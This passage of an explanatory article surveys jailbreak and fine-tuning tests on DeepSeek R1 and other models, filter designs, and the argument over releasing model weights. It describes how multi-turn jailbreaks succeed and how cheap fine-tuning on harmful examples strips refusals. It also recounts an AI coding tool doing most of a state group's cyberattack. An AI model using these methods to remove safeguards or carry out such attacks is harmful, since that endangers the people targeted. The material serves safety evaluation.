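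Cisco's 2026 tests made a cleaner comparison, and the result is evidence against the firm's 2025 suggestion. The success rate of attacks over several messages was 44.83 percentage points lower with the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast turned on and everything else in the evaluation unchanged. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, had already found that o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many attacks better when they used more computation for reasoning, with some important exceptions.

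Reasoning doesn't always make a model safer. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) tested A.X K2 on 224 adversarial prompts in Korean and found it more vulnerable with reasoning switched on. Other models in the same test did not show this effect, and the report concluded that extended reasoning is "not inherently safer or less safe".

#### Distilled models and lost refusals

Cisco's suspicion of distillation has better support for the distilled models themselves. Zhou and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 with Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek had started from. The distilled model answered safely 46.0% of the time on the broad set of harmful prompts, compared with 52.9% for Llama, and 43.2% of the time in tests of misuse with a code interpreter, compared with 70.4%. However, jailbreaks worked less often on the distilled model (74.6%) than on Llama (82.1%).

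The likely reason is how the distilled models were trained. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 samples of R1's output, and there is no record of safety training for them like the round R1 received. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) examines fine-tuning that is meant to weaken them.

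In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied where refusal fails in reasoning models, including distilled versions of R1. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the numbers inside a model, whether it would refuse. In the poorly protected models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then collapsed in the last few tokens before the answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the collapse shrank and the models refused more often. Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no collapse, so reasoning training does not always have this effect.

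Repairing the damage also takes little data. Yin and colleagues selected the training examples with the sharpest collapse and got about as much improvement from 1.7% of the usual safety data as from all of it. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) covers the whole distilled series and reports that distillation had made the models less safe. Additional safety training then made them safer than the originals, with no notable loss of reasoning ability.

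If so little training restores refusals, DeepSeek could have made reasoning cheap without giving up safety. R1's good behaviour on Holistic AI's plain requests suggests that its safety training worked on ordinary requests but did not prepare it for disguised ones. DeepSeek does not seem to have fixed this weakness since. Pelrine reports in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98–100% of attempts, and that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked on it unchanged.

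## What did these tests show about the safety of open-weight models?

The early tests showed that R1's trained refusals were weak. They showed much less about the danger of publishing a model's weights, because a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged. Coverage of R1 often treated three questions as one, though they have different answers.

| Question | How to test it | Result for R1 |
|---|---|---|
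| Does the model itself refuse under attack? | Send jailbreaks to the model without filters | Rarely: 85.9% of answers were unsafe in DeepSeek's own test |
| Do added filters protect a service built on the model? | Send jailbreaks to the whole service | Mostly: 4.3% of answers were unsafe in the same test |
| Can someone who downloads the model remove its refusals? | Fine-tune it on harmful examples | Yes, for a distilled version |

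A jailbreak test run directly on a model's weights measures the model's own refusals, while one run on the developer's chatbot measures the model and its filters together. Neither test can show whether someone could remove the refusals. Even if R1 had resisted all four of Adversa's attacks, a person who downloaded it could still have tried to remove its refusals through further training.

Fortune reported Cisco's results as holes in the safeguards of DeepSeek's "chatbot", although Cisco had described a test of the model. One reader drew this distinction in the comments under Cisco's post, telling another, "You're confusing the model with the service." *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats R1's weakness against jailbreaks and users' freedom to alter its safety mechanisms as a single problem, but a jailbreak doesn't alter the model.

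### What DeepSeek's filters did

DeepSeek published its own safety evaluation with its 2025 Nature paper on R1. Some of the paper's comparison scores date from April 2025, so the company finished the evaluation more than two months after releasing the model.

The evaluation covers R1 with and without the filter on DeepSeek's servers. After each exchange, the filter compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety rules to DeepSeek-V3, whose assessment determines whether the service withdraws the answer.

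With the filter on, the service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak requests and gave unsafe answers to 4.3%. For the same safety questions asked without jailbreaks, unsafe answers fell from 25.2% with the filter off to 8.5% with it on. The filtered service therefore gave unsafe answers less often to jailbreaks than to plain questions, perhaps because jailbreaks are more likely to contain a listed keyword.

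With its filter, R1 did better than OpenAI's o1, which gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the jailbreaks. This is the fair comparison because DeepSeek's figures for other companies' models include those companies' filters. DeepSeek built R1's filter and chose the jailbreaks, so R1 may not beat o1 on other tests, but the filter clearly made a large difference.

Adversa's result is hard to reconcile with a filter this good. If each attack had a 4.3% chance of success, all four would succeed about three times in a million. Adversa picked attacks it expected to work, which raises the odds, but probably not by enough to explain four successes. Either DeepSeek's chatbot had weaker filters in January 2025, or Adversa reached the model some other way.

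DeepSeek recommends that companies running R1 on their own servers build a similar filter. A company could reproduce most of the system because the paper includes the instructions that V3 receives, and V3 is also open-weight. However, a person who wants harmful answers from R1 has no reason to add a filter.

### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

FAR.AI, a safety research group in Berkeley, California, tested whether fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals, and published the results in *Illusory Safety* on 3 February 2025. Its researchers used the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 and three closed models that customers could fine-tune: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. They trained each model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and taught it to respond to a particular jailbreak. A grading model then scored each answer on how specific and convincing it was, and gave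 refusals a zero.

Before fine-tuning, the four models refused almost every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. But high scores can be misleading. One version of the distilled R1 scored over 93% even though it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse. The researchers therefore read the answers from a different version before reporting its score, and found that most were detailed.

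The post's summary refers to R1, but the team fine-tuned only the distilled model. It planned to fine-tune the full R1 for a later paper. That paper, published in July 2025, lists no version of R1 among its models. Fine-tuning the full model would require far more hardware, but there is little reason to think its refusals would remain intact. DeepSeek acknowledges that fine-tuning could compromise them.

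The July paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), does give final results for closed models. It covers nine from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, two of them only partly tested. The strongest method consistently brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score. Each fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models checked for general knowledge kept roughly their original scores. In further experiments on two small open-weight models, fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples removed refusals almost entirely.

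Keeping a model's weights secret therefore does not protect it if its developer sells fine-tuning. However, according to *Illusory Safety*, a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks on the closed models. A developer can add such a filter or stop offering fine-tuning, but it can do neither for a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

### The US government's evaluation

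On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation of R1, its update R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The evaluation compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

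Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using the companies' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI probably tested DeepSeek's models without filters and GPT-5 and Opus 4 with them, which would explain part of the gap in how easy they were to hack.

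Having open weights probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. Ticong gives a range of 5–12% for the American models under jailbreaks. If that range includes gpt-oss, the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as the closed models did.

The evaluation was also political. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". Still, the figure for R1-0528 is close to the figure DeepSeek itself found for the original R1 without filters.

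CAISI's announcement does not mention Adversa, nor does its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, or the safety report in DeepSeek's paper. These documents give no reason to think that Adversa's tests influenced the US government or DeepSeek.

### The case against releasing weights

In *Illusory Safety*, Brendan Murphy, Adam Gleave, Kellin Pelrine and their co-authors argue that once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall it or effectively restrict access to it. They add that preventing harm means closing every hole, because an attacker needs only one. They want developers to judge each model as if it would never refuse a request, and to show before release that it could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

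A developer also can't fix copies of a model that people have downloaded. When Wallarm reported a flaw in DeepSeek's hosted service, DeepSeek fixed it for every user, but it can't do that for downloaded copies of R1. Pelrine warns that once someone shares a working jailbreak for an open-weight model, others can use it indefinitely.

Developers also lose the ability to monitor how a model is used when people run it on their own machines. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the group from starting, but the company could notice the activity because it ran the model as a service. If the group had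 used an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have had nothing to monitor.

### The case for releasing them

Defenders reply that companies using an open-weight model can add their own guardrails, and DeepSeek's test suggests that these can work well. Guardrails address the risk that an honest company's customers might misuse its chatbot, but the critics are worried about people who download the model to misuse it and would never install a filter.

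Outsiders can also inspect and improve an open model. Yin and colleagues could trace where refusals collapse in distilled versions of R1 because they had access to the models' internals. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a modified version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. However, people can also modify an open model to remove its refusals, and attackers can still use the original R1 instead of the safer version.

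Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that closed models are not inherently safer, using the example of an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A defender who has a model's weights can keep using it even when a closed service refuses to help. Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI make the related argument that refusing to explain a basic security tool to a developer protects nobody, because an attacker can turn to a more permissive model.

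The most important argument for openness is that releasing a model's weights adds little danger if closed models and a web search already provide the same help. Even *Illusory Safety* concedes that people can do harm in many ways without AI, and that the models of early 2025 were not extremely different from traditional threats. Neither Adversa nor Cisco reported comparing R1's answers with what a web search would have found. Their tests therefore can't show how much harm R1 added, though it was probably very little for some requests, such as hot-wiring a car.

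That defence has become harder to make as models have improved. Oathout and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI put the best Chinese models roughly eight months behind the best American ones. Defenders can say that closed models could do anything an open Chinese model can do, and could do it months earlier. The open model may still add danger by helping people whom a closed model's filters, or the company watching for misuse, would have stopped.

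### Open and closed models in 2026

Tests in 2026 found weak refusals in some models of both kinds.

| Source | Models | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelrine, May | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | Direct harmful requests | 0% |
| Pelrine, May | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | Three kinds of attack | 98–100% |
| Cisco, May | 15 closed models | Single prompts | 2.19–64.91% |
| Cisco, May | 15 closed models | Attacks over several messages | 7.89–88.30% |
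| Oathout and colleagues, November | Leading open-weight model | 1,849 cyber misuse prompts | 44% |
| Oathout and colleagues, November | Closed frontier models | The same prompts | Under 16% each; the best two under 1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same weakness as R1, but more extreme. The three attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI ran the attacks through DeepSeek's official API, so any filters there failed too. None of the attacks required the weights, so a closed model with the same training could have failed in the same way. But unlike the developer of a closed model, DeepSeek can't patch the copies people have downloaded.

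Scale AI's figures are the best evidence of a gap between open and closed models, because every model received the same prompts. With 1,849 prompts, chance would move the 44% by only about two percentage points. But the comparison includes only one leading open-weight model, so it can't show what is typical of open models. An AI judge graded the answers, and Scale AI sells red teaming.

Closed models varied widely in Cisco's tests. When attacks continued over several messages, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco tested the models without the content filters that a finished product might add. Its rates are not comparable with Scale AI's, but they show that a model is not safe simply because it is closed.

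An open-weight model can also resist jailbreaks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In another test, it never refused to work on ten tasks that involved building software exploits, apparently because nothing in them was openly malicious.

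CAISI also explains that good refusals are not enough for an open model, because people who run the model themselves can remove them. A test that uses only prompts therefore gives a lower bound on how easily those people could misuse it. This limit also applies to the R1 tests.

### DeepSeek's new release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model on the company's own service and for releasing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will test each model without its external filters before releasing the weights. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare the model with what is already available.

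| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least level with the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of critical risks, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least level with leading closed models | Documented safety margin and approval by the ethics committee |

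The tiers apply the argument about added harm. A model in the lowest tier adds little harm because people can already download a stronger one. But each release also raises the baseline for judging the next. A model that needs committee approval today could fall into the lowest tier once a rival publishes a stronger one, although it would be no less dangerous. If several developers used the same rule, open models could become much more dangerous without any single release seeming to add much harm.

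The policy sets no fixed numerical limits and relies on expert judgement. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the ethics committee will have at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams, and will invite outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

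The Chinese government could also impose its own limits on open-weight models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both open models and control over them, and has not yet decided how to balance the two.

ChinaTechNews mentions no tests of models after fine-tuning. Testing a model without its external filters shows how it behaves when people first download it. Unless DeepSeek also tries to remove the model's refusals through fine-tuning, it will miss the kind of attack that FAR.AI carried out on the distilled R1 in February 2025.
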